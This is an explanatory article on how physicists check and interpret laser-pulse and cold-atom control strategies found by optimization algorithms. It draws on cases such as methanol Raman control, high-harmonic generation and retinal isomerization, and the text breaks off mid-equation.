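# How experimental scientists validate control strategies found by optimizers they cannot explain

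## Control strategies, optimizers and the checks physicists use

Experimental physicists often let a computer program choose an apparatus's settings. The program proposes settings, the apparatus runs with them, a detector returns a number that measures how well the run went, and the program uses that number to choose the next settings. This loop may repeat a hundred times or a million. Sometimes the final settings work better than any the physicists had designed themselves, and nobody in the laboratory can explain why. The physicists then have to decide whether to believe the result and how to test it.

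An experiment at the University of Waterloo is a small example of the loop. In *Optimizing loading of cold cesium atoms into a hollow-core fiber*, Anderson, Venuturumilli and colleagues (2025) tried to load as many cold atoms as possible into the hollow core of a glass fiber, which is 7 micrometers wide. Lasers and magnetic fields first cool a cloud of atoms above the fiber. The atoms then fall, and another laser beam guides some of them into the core. To count them, the team sends a pulse of light down the fiber. Each atom absorbs light until it drops into a state that no longer absorbs, so the number of photons missing from the pulse gives an estimate of the number of atoms. A program that adjusted only the power and frequency of the cooling light increased the number of loaded atoms from almost none to about 600 over 128 runs.

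A control strategy is the full set of settings, fixed or varying in time, that physicists apply to an apparatus to produce a desired result. In the Waterloo experiment, it consists of nine adjustable settings, which cover laser powers, frequencies and durations and the strength and timing of the magnetic fields. An optimizer is an algorithm that searches for the control strategy with the best measured or simulated score. The Waterloo group used M-LOOP, an open-source package. The search was a closed-loop optimization because each trial ran on the real apparatus and the optimizer used its result to choose the next trial.

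The cost function is the number that the optimizer drives down. One of the Waterloo cost functions was 2 minus the number of atoms in thousands, so that more atoms meant a lower cost. Physicists can also build side conditions into the score. Werschnik and Gross (2007), in *Quantum Optimal Control Theory*, a tutorial on calculating laser pulses from theory, maximize

yield − α ∫ ε(t)² dt,

where ε(t) is the electric field of the laser at time t and α fixes how heavily the energy of the pulse counts against it. Anything the physicists leave out of the score, the optimizer is free to sacrifice.

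Some optimizers also build a surrogate model, a statistical model fitted to past trials that predicts the score of untried settings. The Waterloo program used a Gaussian process, which predicts the atom number, with an error bar, for each untried combination of power and frequency. The program can then choose settings for the next run where the prediction is good or the error bar is wide.

A policy is a trained rule that turns observations into actions during an experiment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Individual Atomic Control and Cooling*, Peters, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to slow a single cesium atom trapped by a laser beam inside an optical cavity, a space between mirrors. The atom's motion changes how much light passes through the cavity, and the network uses the recent record of that light to raise or lower the strength of the trap. It learned through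 trial and reward, known as reinforcement learning, first in a simulation and then on the apparatus. The policy cooled the atom with a time constant of 388 microseconds, about two swings of the atom in its trap. Because a policy produces a new sequence of settings in every run, unlike the Waterloo settings, which can be written down beforehand, checking the sequence from one run is not enough to check the policy.

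### Letting the experiment guide the search

*Control of quantum phenomena* (2009), a review of the field, traces the practice to a 1992 paper by Richard Judson and Herschel Rabitz, "Teaching lasers to control molecules". Chemists had long hoped to break a chosen bond by tuning a laser to it. The first attempts failed because, as Werschnik and Gross recount, the energy spread through the molecule too fast and only heated it. A shaped pulse might do better, but calculating the right shape means solving Schrödinger's equation, which takes exponentially more work as the number of particles grows. Physicists also knew the forces inside large molecules only roughly.

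Judson and Rabitz proposed finding the laser pulse by experiment instead of calculating it. The experimenter fires a pulse and measures the product, a learning algorithm alters the pulse, and the cycle repeats on fresh molecules. The molecules respond as the Schrödinger equation would have predicted if anyone had been able to solve it. Judson and Rabitz tested the idea in a simulation, in which the algorithm learned to excite chosen rotations of a two-atom molecule.

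The scheme needs no model of the molecule. It also needs no measurement of the laser field, since the pulse shaper's settings are enough to repeat a pulse. Laboratory noise lowers the scores of fragile solutions, so the scheme tends to eliminate them. Each trial takes about a thousandth of a second, according to Princeton University's *Rabitz pioneers 'editing' technique for molecules* (2001). The review *Quantum feedback* (2014) counted more than 150 successful experiments.

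A pulse calculated from a model comes with a derivation, but it is only as good as the model. The loop produces pulses that have already worked on the real molecules, but without a derivation. Rabitz recognized this early. He told Princeton's reporter that control was the original goal and that "What is the mechanism here?" was a different question. *Quantum Physics Under Control* (Walmsley and Rabitz, 2003) treats finding the mechanism as a second goal, which takes extra experiments and simulations after the optimizer has finished.

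### The search, the solution and the physics

A successful strategy can puzzle its users because they do not understand the search algorithm, the solution it returned, or the physics that makes the solution work. These gaps in understanding occur separately more often than one might expect.

Physicists can fully understand how an optimizer searches without understanding the solution it finds. The genetic algorithm in *Coherent control using adaptive learning algorithms*, by Pearson, White and colleagues, starts with about 60 random laser pulses, measures how well each one does, and builds the next 60 by swapping and altering pieces of the better ones. The bookkeeping is simple enough to do by hand. But the pulse shaper uses 8 bits for the strength and 8 for the phase of each of 100 colors of light, which allows 2^1600 different pulses, and the best pulse it finds may be a list of several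 dozen phases that resembles nothing in a textbook.

Neural networks show the same split. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that the training procedure is transparent enough for beginners to write their own versions, while the trained network is opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that training can be opaque too, since even designers with full access to it may not understand how the network learned. Both can be right, because someone can know every step of a procedure without knowing why the steps produced the result they did. The same holds for the genetic algorithm, where a complete record of every swap would not explain why this pulse performed best.

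Physicists can read a list of nine laser and magnet settings but may still not know why those settings load more atoms. They can also explain some of what a controller does when they can't interpret the controller itself. Nobody can read a mechanism off the weights of the atom-cooling network, but Peters and colleagues worked out in simulation what force it applied to the atom at each velocity. It was a drag force with a peak about twice that of a standard controller, which explains much of the faster cooling.

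Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, collect several philosophical accounts of opacity. For Paul Humphreys, a computation is opaque when it has too many steps for a person to inspect. For Eric Winsberg, writing about climate models, a model is opaque when we don't know which features account for its successes and failures. Winsberg's account fits laboratory work better. To physicists, an opaque solution is one whose success they can measure but cannot derive or explain, such as the settings of a magneto-optical trap (a device that collects cold atoms) with 63 adjustable values.

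### Local optima and tied solutions

Physicists picture the search for a control strategy as a climb. Each strategy is a point on a map, and its score is the height of the ground there. Chakrabarti and Rabitz (2007), in *Quantum Control Landscapes*, call this surface a control landscape. A local optimum is a peak lower than the highest one, where every small change of settings makes the score worse, though some distant combination would do better. *Are there traps in quantum control landscapes?* (2015) illustrates this with a drawing of one tall peak among several lower ones, where a search that only moves uphill will most likely end on a lower peak.

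A genetic algorithm can jump to settings far from those it has already tried, which is one reason Pearson and colleagues chose it. Physicists still can't tell from a search's scores alone whether it found the best settings, so they usually repeat it from different starting points and compare the results. Several of the Waterloo runs ended near the same 600 to 700 atoms, and a uniform manual scan of power and frequency found the same best region. That scan was feasible because only two settings varied. Ten values for each of nine settings would give a billion combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at one run per second.

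Theorists have argued about how common these lower peaks are in quantum experiments. Chakrabarti and Rabitz concluded in *Quantum Control Landscapes* that the landscapes contain none. A later paper with the same main title (2010) constructed examples of landscapes that have them. Russell and Rabitz's *Quantum Control Landscapes are Almost Always Trap Free* (2016) proved that such cases are exceptional for a broad class of isolated systems with finitely many energy levels, given adequate control resources.

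That last condition matters most in the laboratory, where lasers have limited power and pulse shapers have a limited number of adjustable settings. In simulations in *Exploring Constrained Quantum Control Landscapes* (Moore and Rabitz, 2011), too few settings or too weak a pulse created false summits. Time limits matter too. *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* (2025) describes a problem in which very short procedures cannot reach the best result and long ones can reach it in many ways. For durations in between, the landscape is rugged and finding the best strategy is exponentially hard. *Toward a Theory of Phase Transitions in Quantum Control Landscapes* (2024) cites a chain of quantum bits with exponentially many almost-optimal strategies, each on its own peak.

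Ties also arise on a perfectly smooth landscape, mostly because the settings outnumber the independent ways to lower the yield. Moore and Rabitz explain that when a laser moves a quantum system with N energy levels from one state to another, at most 2N − 2 independent combinations of settings lower the yield from the top of the landscape. With five levels, that limit is eight, so a pulse shaper with 100 suitable settings would leave at least 92 directions in which the pulse can change shape without lowering the yield. The best pulses then form a connected family whose members can look quite different from one another. *Control of quantum phenomena* reports a laboratory measurement of such families in which pulses with equal yield worked through different patterns of interference.

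Much of the highest-scoring pulse's shape may be accidental. Pearson and colleagues, for example, found that their algorithm left random variations in the settings and that a smoothing step made the pulses easier to interpret. Because of such accidental differences, two runs that return different strategies with equal scores do not contradict each other.

### Questions to put to a result

Physicists can test a strategy before they can explain it. Doboszewski and Elder defend much the same approach for the algorithms that turn telescope data into images of black holes. They suggest trying the method on cases where the answer is already known by other means, keeping track of its biases, and looking for agreement with independent methods. For control strategies, the checks can be summarized as five questions.

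- Does the gain survive a second, independent measurement? Picking the best of many noisy scores favors the lucky ones. If 200 strategies are equally good and each reading scatters by 5 percent, the top reading will lie about 14 percent too high on average. Repeating the winning run removes the luck. A different kind of measurement guards against a strategy that improves the reading and nothing else. In the atom-cooling experiment the light mainly recorded motion along one axis, so a controller could have heated the atom in directions nobody was watching. Peters and colleagues therefore made the atom's survival in the trap their central test.
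- Does it survive another day or another apparatus? This is a transfer test, and a move from simulator to laboratory counts as one. The simulation of Peters and colleagues followed the experiment's trends near the training conditions and disagreed more on the other side of the atomic resonance, mainly, they think, because it left out some of the atom's excited states. Doboszewski and Elder give a starker case from cosmology. A network estimated the matter density of simulated universes to within 10 percent from a single galaxy, then failed on galaxies from a different simulation.
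- Which parts matter? Ablation means removing or freezing one part of a solution and measuring how much performance is lost.
- Does it beat a properly run baseline? The baseline is the rival method or human design, and it deserves the same care in tuning as the new solution. Peters and colleagues first tuned a standard controller to match their network's survival rate, and only then compared cooling speeds, again in simulation. Pearson and colleagues, who wanted a pulse that produced as little frequency-doubled light as possible, pushed the obvious simple design to the limit of their equipment before concluding that the learned pulse was better.
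- Does it agree with known physics? This is a physical-plausibility check. Anderson and colleagues could account for the bad regions of their map, since weak light cools poorly and light too close to the atomic resonance heats the atoms. Disagreement is harder to interpret. It may point to a faulty measurement, or to a limit that does not apply to the case at hand.

### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

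Ablation seems the most direct way to understand a working solution, but it has a weakness. In an invented example, an optimizer's strategy for collecting atoms has two unusual features, a brief dip in laser power and a ramp in the magnetic field. The table gives the number of atoms collected, in thousands, for two versions of the apparatus.

| Features in place | Apparatus where either feature does the job | Apparatus where each feature needs the other |
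|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Dip only | 90 | 40 |
| Ramp only | 90 | 40 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

On the apparatus where either feature alone produces most of the gain, removing the dip reduces the gain by 10, and so does removing the ramp. A physicist who tested only single removals would call both features minor, although removing them together reduces the gain by 60. On the apparatus where each feature works only with the other, removing either one reduces the gain by 60. Adding those two losses gives 120, twice the total gain.

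The interaction between the two features equals the score with both, minus the two scores with one feature each, plus the score with neither. It would be zero if the features acted independently. Here it is −40 on the machine where either feature suffices and +60 on the machine where they depend on each other. A common averaging method credits each feature with its mean contribution over every order in which the features could be added. It assigns 30 to the dip and 30 to the ramp on both machines, so it doesn't show this difference.

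Researchers who study neural networks by removing components have the same problem. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components compensate for a deleted one, so the measured loss understates what the deleted component did. It recommends shifting a component's signal by graded amounts instead of only deleting it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backups directly, by finding components whose removal hurts performance more after a chosen set of others has been removed.

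A policy can rearrange itself in this way because its next action depends on what it has just observed, but a fixed list of laser settings cannot, and any redundancy there lies in the physics. Physicists must also decide whether to let the optimizer retune the remaining settings after each removal. Without retuning, the ablation tests whether this particular solution relies on the removed part. With retuning, it tests whether good solutions need that part at all. The two answers can easily differ because many solutions perform equally well.

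Testing every combination would be conclusive, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Twenty parts make about a million combinations. Testing them all takes under twenty minutes in a laser experiment that runs a thousand trials a second, and twelve days in a cold-atom experiment that runs one trial a second.

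## Laser pulses shaped by learning algorithms: finding which parts do the work

Laser trials are quick, so physicists who let an algorithm shape their pulses can take many extra measurements after the search ends. They have used those measurements, together with the search records, to find out which parts of the pulse the algorithm found produce the desired effect.

### Shaping and breeding a pulse

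A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second. Pulse shapers adjust a pulse's colors because no shutter is fast enough to directly shape a pulse that lasts a hundred femtoseconds. Any pulse this short contains a band of colors, and its shape in time depends on how their waves line up. In the apparatus of Pearson and colleagues, a grating spreads the colors side by side across a crystal that carries a sound wave. The sound wave can weaken each color or shift its phase, which is the position of its wave crests. The colors then recombine into a pulse with a new shape. Other laboratories use a row of liquid-crystal pixels instead of the crystal.

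The electric field that leaves the shaper is a sum over colors,

E(t) = ∫ a(ω) exp[iφ(ω)] exp(iωt) dω,

where a(ω) is the strength of the color with frequency ω and φ(ω) is its phase. If all the phases are equal, the crests coincide at one instant and the pulse is as short as its colors allow. Lozovoy, Zhu and colleagues (2008), in *Control of Molecular Fragmentation Using Shaped Femtosecond Pulses*, show what other choices do. A phase that grows with the square of the distance from the central color stretches the pulse, so that the colors arrive one after another. Physicists call this chirp. A phase that follows a sine wave across the colors breaks the pulse into a train of smaller ones. Many experiments change only the phases, which leaves the pulse's energy alone and redistributes it in time.

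The genetic algorithm of Pearson and colleagues represents a pulse as a string of numbers, called genes, most of which are phases. A pulse's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, the measured score. The best few pulses also pass unchanged into the next generation, so they aren't lost by chance. Crossover cuts the strings of two parents at the same two random places and swaps the middle pieces. Mutation gives randomly chosen genes new random values, and a gentler version changes them only slightly.

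Pearson and colleagues also made these breeding methods compete. A method earned credit when it produced a pulse better than the previous generation's best, or an ancestor of such a pulse, and methods with more credit produced more of the later pulses. The credits reflected some of the physics. In a search that controlled how pairs of sodium atoms ionize, a method that exchanged stretches of time between two pulses gained credit relative to methods that exchanged bands of color. This fits other measurements in the same experiment, which showed that the outcome depended on the light's intensity.

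### Features that do nothing

Accidental features remain in a winning pulse because nothing removes harmless wiggles in the phase. For example, the phase of a color that carries almost no light can take any value without affecting the molecules, but it still appears in the list of settings and looks like part of the solution.

Even the best pulse can't show on its own which of its features are necessary. Pearson and colleagues used two checks that draw on more of the data. They repeated the search from different random starting pulses, reasoning that a structure that keeps recurring is probably needed. They also measured how much each gene varied among the pulses of one generation. Late in a methanol search, the surviving pulses had nearly the same phases for the bright colors but different phases for the dark ones.

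Both checks have gaps. A structure can recur because the shaper or the breeding methods favor it. Smoothing, for example, will produce smooth phases in every run. The gene-by-gene comparison can miss a feature that matters physically if it is spread over the whole string. Delaying half of the colors relative to the other half is one simple change to the pulse, but it changes a dozen genes together, and none of them stands out.

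### Principal control analysis

In *Extracting quantum dynamics from genetic learning algorithms through principal control analysis*, White, Pearson and Bucksbaum (2004) used pulses with about 25 genes but expected the result to depend on only two or three combinations of them. They looked for these combinations in the record of every pulse the search had tried, including the bad ones.

The analysis starts with the differences between neighboring phases, δ_i = x_(i+1) − x_i, because shifting all the phases by the same amount has no effect that matters. From all the trial pulses the physicists then calculate the covariance matrix,

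C_ij = ⟨δ_i δ_j⟩ − ⟨δ_i⟩⟨δ_j⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the trials. An entry is large and positive if two differences tended to rise and fall together during the search, and near zero if they varied independently.

An invented pulse with only three differences illustrates the next step. Over all the trials, the first two differences each have a variance of 4 and share a covariance of 3, while the third has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The covariance matrix therefore has the rows (4, 3, 0), (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its eigenvectors are uncorrelated combinations of the differences, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one combination. The combination in which the first two differences rise together has an eigenvalue of 7, which is seven ninths of the search's total variance. The combination in which the first rises as the second falls has an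 eigenvalue of 1, as does the third difference alone.

A large eigenvalue does not show that an eigenvector matters, because a search can vary pulses widely in a direction that has no effect on the molecules. For each eigenvector, White and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly a pulse's position along it correlated with the pulse's fitness. They kept the few with the strongest correlation, which they called the principal controls, and set the winning pulse's components along all the others to zero. If the winner in the invented example had differences of 3, 2 and 1, and only the first combination correlated with fitness, the reduced pulse would have differences of 2.5, 2.5 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 12.5, compared with 14 for the original, so the reduced pulse keeps 89 percent of the original shape.

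White and colleagues applied this to liquid methanol, whose carbon–hydrogen bonds can stretch in a symmetric or an antisymmetric way. A strong pulse excites one stretch or the other, and each shifts some of the scattered light to its own color, so the spectrum shows which stretch the pulse excited. The learning search covered 2,720 pulses, with each stretch as a target. The three combinations with the largest eigenvalues also correlated best with fitness, and two of them were enough to describe the control of each stretch. The reduced pulse kept 66 percent of the original for the symmetric stretch and 88 percent for the antisymmetric one.

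To connect the reduced pulses with the molecule, the group calculated how quickly the pulses' brightness rose and fell. In both cases the reduction strengthened a pulsation near 3 terahertz (three trillion cycles per second). The two stretching vibrations of methanol differ in frequency by about the same amount, and Pearson and Bucksbaum had built a simple model around that difference in *Control of Raman lasing in the non-impulsive regime*. In the model, light that pulsates at the difference frequency couples the two vibrations and steers the energy toward one or the other, depending on the timing of the pulsation. The timings in the two reduced pulses differed by a quarter of a cycle, as the model required.

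The figures of 66 and 88 percent measure resemblance to the winning pulse, not performance. White and colleagues report no trial in which they fired the reduced pulses into methanol, which would have been the direct ablation test. The correlations can also mislead, because a genetic algorithm passes on useless features together with useful ones, so a useless feature can spread through the population and correlate with fitness. The same laboratory had already suspected the 3 terahertz frequency from the look of its best pulses, so the match there was not a blind prediction.

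Experiments that deliberately changed part of a pulse provide better support. Many of the winning pulses in methanol consisted of two frequency bands about 3.3 terahertz apart. Pearson and Bucksbaum took one such pulse and varied only the phase between the bands. The scattered light shifted back and forth between the two stretching vibrations, though less completely than under the full search, so this phase accounted for only part of the control. Their simulation reproduced the oscillation after they fitted two parameters, the coupling strength and the starting phase, to the data. This agreement is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because both parameters were adjustable and any effect of a phase must repeat after a full cycle.

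Pearson and colleagues had earlier tested a rival explanation. An intense pulse creates new colors of light as it passes through a liquid, and these might have given one stretch a head start over the other. The group replaced the methanol with a mixture of ordinary benzene and benzene made with heavy hydrogen, which put the two competing vibrations in different molecules. The new colors should still have been able to favor either vibration, but coupling within a single molecule could not. The algorithm selected the vibration of ordinary benzene but never that of the heavy benzene. This result is evidence against the rival explanation but does not rule it out.

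Principal control analysis gives the physicist a shorter description of the pulse, much as quantum computing researchers have reduced some numerically found pulses to formulas. The physicist still has to work out how the pulse produces its effect.

### Marking parts of a pulse and reading the marks

Quantum interference makes it risky to study a pulse by deleting parts of it. An atom may be able to reach the same final state by two routes. Quantum theory gives each route an amplitude, a complex number, and the chance of reaching the state is proportional to |U₁ + U₂|², the squared size of the sum. If the two amplitudes are equal and in step, blocking either route cuts the signal to a quarter, a loss of three quarters. The two losses add up to one and a half times the whole signal. Single removals cause the same problem when two features of a solution need each other.

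Mitra and Rabitz proposed a way around this in *Identifying mechanisms in the control of quantum dynamics through Hamiltonian encoding* (2003) and tried it on simulated systems. The experimenter leaves the pulse whole and adds a small, known pattern of changes to one part of it over a series of shots. Each route that uses this part carries the pattern into the final signal, where a calculation can pick it out. Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz described the first laboratory version in *Laboratory implementation of quantum-control-mechanism identification through Hamiltonian encoding and observable decoding* (2010). They applied it to a crystal that doubles the frequency of light, and the results agreed well with simulation.

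In *Manipulating Quantum Pathways on the Fly*, Rey-de-Castro, Leghtas and Rabitz (2013) studied rubidium vapor. A laser pulse about 30 femtoseconds long, with 160 adjustable phases, lifts the atoms to an excited state through either of two intermediate states. The atoms later glow blue-violet, and the brightness shows how many reached the excited state but not which intermediate state they passed through.

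The two routes use different colors, so the physicists could mark them separately. They added a phase f₁ to some of the colors that route 1 needs and a phase f₂ to all of the colors in one step of route 2, and varied both phases over 36 measurements. Part of route 1 stays unmarked. Calling the unmarked part a and the marked part b, so that U₁ = a + b, the signal is proportional to

|a + b exp(if₁) + U₂ exp(if₂)|².

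Multiplying this out gives a constant and three kinds of varying term:

- a\*b, which follows the pattern of f₁
- a\*U₂, which follows the pattern of f₂
- bU₂\*, which follows the pattern of f₁ − f₂

The asterisk marks the complex conjugate. Rey-de-Castro and colleagues chose the patterns so that a calculation could separate the three terms. Dividing the first term by the second gives b/U₂, and dividing the conjugate of the first by the conjugate of the third gives a/U₂. Adding the two gives U₁/U₂, the ratio the researchers wanted. Part of route 1 has to stay unmarked because if a were zero, the first two terms would vanish, and the remaining one would give the relative phase of the routes but not their relative strength.

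The group first had the algorithm maximize the glow. For the winning pulse, the size of U₁/U₂ was 0.69, so the pulse used both routes at comparable strength. The group then had the algorithm maximize the ratio instead, measuring it afresh for each new pulse. This search raised the ratio to about 81, and a search in the opposite direction made route 2 about 40 times as strong as route 1. Whenever a term in a denominator was too small to distinguish from noise, the group replaced it with three times the noise level. The noise therefore partly determines how large a ratio can get, so the exact values should be treated with some caution.

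Most explanations of an optimized pulse come after the fact. Here the physicists used their account of the routes to aim for a different behavior, and they achieved it in both directions. But the test was easy, because the level diagram of rubidium is well known and the formula for the ratio assumes that only two-step routes matter. Rey-de-Castro and colleagues also point out that in this atom one could close a route simply by blocking its colors. They expect the method to be most useful where no isolated color belongs to one route. For a large molecule, though, the experimenter would know much less about which routes to look for.

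### Two mechanisms recovered with the help of theory

In the next two cases the physicists had a theory of the molecule or atom, and the optimized pulse gave them something to test it on. Bartels, Murnane and colleagues (2004), in *Learning from learning algorithms*, studied high-harmonic generation, in which an intense laser pulse makes argon atoms emit light at odd multiples of the laser's frequency. The score rewarded a bright 27th harmonic next to dim neighbors,

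f = 1 − (b₂₅ + b₂₉) / 2b₂₇,

where b is the brightness of each harmonic. After about 100 generations of about 100 trials each, the 27th harmonic was nearly ten times brighter. Nobody had predicted that a pulse could single out one harmonic in this way.

The group found the mechanism by comparing the experiment with theory. Twice in each laser cycle, the field pulls an electron out of the atom and may drive it back. If the electron returns, it gives up its energy as a flash of high-frequency light, whose phase depends on the electron's path. About ten half-cycles contribute to the 27th harmonic, and with an ordinary pulse their flashes drift out of step. The learned pulse adjusts the electron's return times so that the flashes add up.

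This account also implies a relationship between neighboring harmonics that nobody had built into it. When the flashes are in step for the 27th harmonic, they drift out of step in opposite directions for the 25th and 29th. A small change to the pulse that brings one neighbor closer into step should push the other further out, so one should brighten as the other dims. Bartels and colleagues could check this with data they already had, because their search had tried thousands of slightly different pulses. In the first four generations, the two neighbors brightened and dimmed together, with a rank correlation of +0.80. The correlation turned negative after about ten generations and grew more negative as the fitness rose. A simulated search showed the same change.

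The scoring rule may have produced some of this. It penalizes the sum of the two neighbors, and Bartels and colleagues followed the best pulse of each generation. Choosing pulses with a low sum tends to favor those in which one neighbor is dim when the other is bright, even if no physics links them. The simulated search used the same rule, so the agreement with theory can't separate the effect of selection from that of physics. Selection can't be the only cause, because the same rule applied early on, when the correlation was strongly positive. Making random changes to the final pulse, with no selection, would settle the question.

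In 2003, Chantal Daniel and colleagues published their work on a manganese compound, CpMn(CO)₃. According to Boas, in *Optimal Pulse Control Deciphered*, they first ran an ordinary search for a pulse that would favor one reaction pathway. The best pulse it found consisted of two smaller pulses in succession. Chemists know this form well from pump-probe experiments, in which a first pulse sets a molecule in motion and a second arrives a set time later to catch it at a particular stage.

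The group then ran pump-probe experiments with unshaped pulses, which showed how the molecule moves after excitation. By combining these with quantum calculations of the compound and simulations of its motion, they worked out what timing and colors a pulse needs to drive the reaction down the chosen path. The evidence for the mechanism is more trustworthy because it came from measurements made independently of the optimizer's search. This approach required several kinds of expertise and a molecule small enough for the quantum calculations. Chemists still use this method. *Coherent Control of Molecular Dissociation by Selective Excitation of Nuclear Wave Packets* describes closed-loop searches as hard to interpret even with special shaping procedures, and points to pump-probe experiments as the way to understand the mechanism.

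### When a longer pulse would have done as well

All of these methods assume that the detailed shape of the pulse matters. Lozovoy and colleagues doubted that it does when the goal is to break up molecules. They fired hundreds of thousands of pulses at 16 compounds, choosing the shapes in advance instead of letting an algorithm search for them. The relative amounts of different fragments often changed by a factor of ten or more, which would have looked like fine control in a closed-loop experiment. But chirped pulses, pulse trains and more intricate shapes gave essentially the same fragments whenever they produced the same total number of ions. In further tests, the researchers traced the changes to the average duration of the pulse.

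For most of these fragments, then, a search with a hundred free phases could produce an elaborate pulse whose only useful property was its length, and stretching the pulse with a single chirp setting would work as well. Any claim that a pulse's shape matters needs to be tested against this simple stretched pulse. In a long, related dispute over the light-sensitive molecule retinal, researchers disagreed about whether phases alone could change the outcome.

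One of the 16 compounds was a close relative of CpMn(CO)₃, with one extra methyl group. The result doesn't overturn the account of Daniel and colleagues, because Lozovoy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment and the pump-probe evidence supports the account independently. But it shows how easily someone could read too much into a two-part pulse without such evidence. Lozovoy and colleagues also found an exception in small, singly charged fragments from molecules stripped of several electrons, which responded strongly to the detailed shape of the pulse.

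### Moving pulses to another laser

A pulse that works for unknown reasons may depend on some quirk of the laser that produced it. Moore Tibbetts, Xing and Rabitz (2013), in *Laboratory Transferability of Optimally Shaped Laser Pulses for Quantum Control*, had a chance to find out when their laboratory moved. They had optimized pulses for breaking up halomethanes, small molecules such as CH₂BrCl that contain chlorine, bromine or iodine. On the first laser, System I, the score was

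J = S₁ / S₂,

where S₁ is the signal from the wanted halogen ion and S₂ the signal from the larger fragment left when the halogen breaks off. After the move they loaded the old phase settings, pixel by pixel, into the shaper of a different laser, System II.

Both laser systems used the same mass spectrometer to count the ions. The test therefore covered the laser, the shaper and the optics but barely tested the detector, and any error the spectrometer made on both systems would have appeared in both sets of results. Moore Tibbetts and colleagues thought a properly set up detector was unlikely to be the main source of differences. The two shapers were also the same model, and the search had described each pulse with only four numbers, which probably made the pulses easier to transfer than if it had used a hundred unrelated phases.

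System II's light had a wavelength about 9 nanometers shorter than System I's, and its focus was weaker than expected. Calculations from pulse energy and beam size put its intensity at about 80 percent of System I's. But System I still produced chlorine atoms missing four electrons when the group halved its intensity, and System II produced almost none, so System II's true intensity was no more than about half of System I's.

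For CH₂BrCl, the pulses from System I scored about 3.0 there and about 1.1 on System II. Moore Tibbetts and colleagues also ran new searches on System II, and the four pulses these produced scored about 1.1 as well, while an unshaped pulse scored about 0.15. The imported pulses therefore worked about as well as the best ones found on System II, and the lower score was due to that laser's weaker light, not a failed transfer. With CH₂ICl, three of the four imported pulses reached at least about 95 percent of the optimum found on System II.

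The group also mapped the score on both lasers while varying just two phase settings. The maps had the same two separate peaks, with the higher one in the same place, though System I's was nearly twice as tall. On both maps, the score changed when the signs of the two settings were reversed. This reversal plays a pulse backward in time without changing its duration, so duration alone can't explain the result. Some of the halogen ions come from molecules that lose several electrons and fly apart, so they may fall under the exception that Lozovoy and colleagues found.

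The failures came from the scoring rule. J becomes very large when S₂ is close to zero, so the search on System I gave a score of zero to any pulse that pushed S₂ below a set threshold. For CH₂I₂, the best pulse produced an S₂ close to this threshold, where the search had been unstable, and the pulse did not transfer reliably.

On System II, pulses optimized for four other compounds worked better on CHBr₃ than the pulse optimized for it. On System I, those four pulses had pushed S₂ below the threshold, and the group tabulated their scores using the threshold value instead of the measured one, which lowered the scores. S₂ never fell that low on System II, which had the weaker laser, so the same pulses received their full scores. During the original search for CHBr₃, the rule would have given any pulse like these a score of zero, so the algorithm may have bred its winner from the remaining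 pulses.

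## Control of the retinal molecule: a result that conflicted with a theorem

Retinal is the molecule that absorbs light in the eye, and some microbes use it to harvest sunlight. When it absorbs a photon, its carbon chain can twist about one double bond and stay in the new shape. Chemists call the two shapes isomers and the change isomerization. In bacteriorhodopsin, a microbial protein that pumps protons out of the cell, retinal changes from a straight isomer, all-trans, to a bent one, 13-cis. According to *Photoinduced isomerization sampling of retinal in bacteriorhodopsin*, this takes about 500 femtoseconds, and free retinal in a solvent reacts much more slowly and less selectively. About 65 percent of the retinal molecules that absorb a photon in bacteriorhodopsin change shape, and the rest return to all-trans.

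*Coherent Control of Retinal Isomerization in Bacteriorhodopsin* (Prokhorenko, Nagy and colleagues, 2006) reported that shaped laser pulses could raise or lower that 65 percent, even in weak light. A general argument from the physics of light absorption implied that this was impossible.

### The 2006 experiment

Prokhorenko and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that started with 30 random pulses and varied the strengths and phases of the colors in each. Twenty picoseconds (trillionths of a second) after each pulse, they used a second pulse to measure how strongly the sample absorbed red light, which shows how much 13-cis retinal has formed. After 30 to 40 generations, the best pulse gave a signal about 23 percent higher than an unshaped 19-femtosecond pulse, the baseline. A search for the worst pulse found one that gave a signal about 24 percent below the baseline. In later measurements,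 the differences were about 20 percent each way, corresponding to yields of 78 percent for the best pulse and 52 percent for the worst. The group attributed the smaller differences mostly to the use of different samples, though some shrinkage is normal when a search selects pulses using noisy measurements.

The experimenters kept the light weak because a strong pulse can hit the same molecule twice and push it into states that do not occur in the natural reaction. During the search, about one molecule in 42 absorbed a photon.

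The best pulse might simply have excited more molecules. To test this, the group measured the light's energy before and after the sample, and found that the best, worst and unshaped pulses lost the same number of photons to within 1 percent. The pulses also differed in color, so the group tried narrow-band pulses at wavelengths from 535 to 610 nanometers and found the same yield throughout. The search had used energies of 16 to 17 nanojoules, but the yield still depended strongly on pulse shape below 1 nanojoule.

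Prokhorenko and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing the phases that the algorithm had chosen for the best pulse but keeping the color strengths. The yield changed by only 5 to 7 percent, so most of the 20 percent effect did not need the phases. They explained that the color strengths alone still gave the pulse much of its structure in time.

The best pulse was a train of about eight smaller pulses with a main period of 145 femtoseconds, while the worst had most of its energy in a single burst. Retinal has a twisting vibration with a period of roughly 170 femtoseconds. Prokhorenko and colleagues proposed that the train drove this vibration in step, so that the molecule's quantum waves reinforced each other on the way to the 13-cis shape. The sample's absorption oscillated with a period of about 170 femtoseconds while the best pulse passed through it. They took this as a clear sign that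 the pulse set the molecule vibrating, but a pulse could do that without changing how many molecules isomerize.

### Why the phase should not matter

Joffre (2007), in *Comment on "Coherent control of retinal isomerization in bacteriorhodopsin"*, objected that the phases could have no effect under the conditions the group described. The argument takes only a few lines, here in a form close to that of Lavigne and Brumer (2019), in *Considerations regarding one-photon phase control*. If each molecule absorbs at most one photon, the final signal S adds up contributions from pairs of frequencies in the light,

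S = ∬ G(ω₁, ω₂) E\*(ω₁) E(ω₂) dω₁ dω₂,

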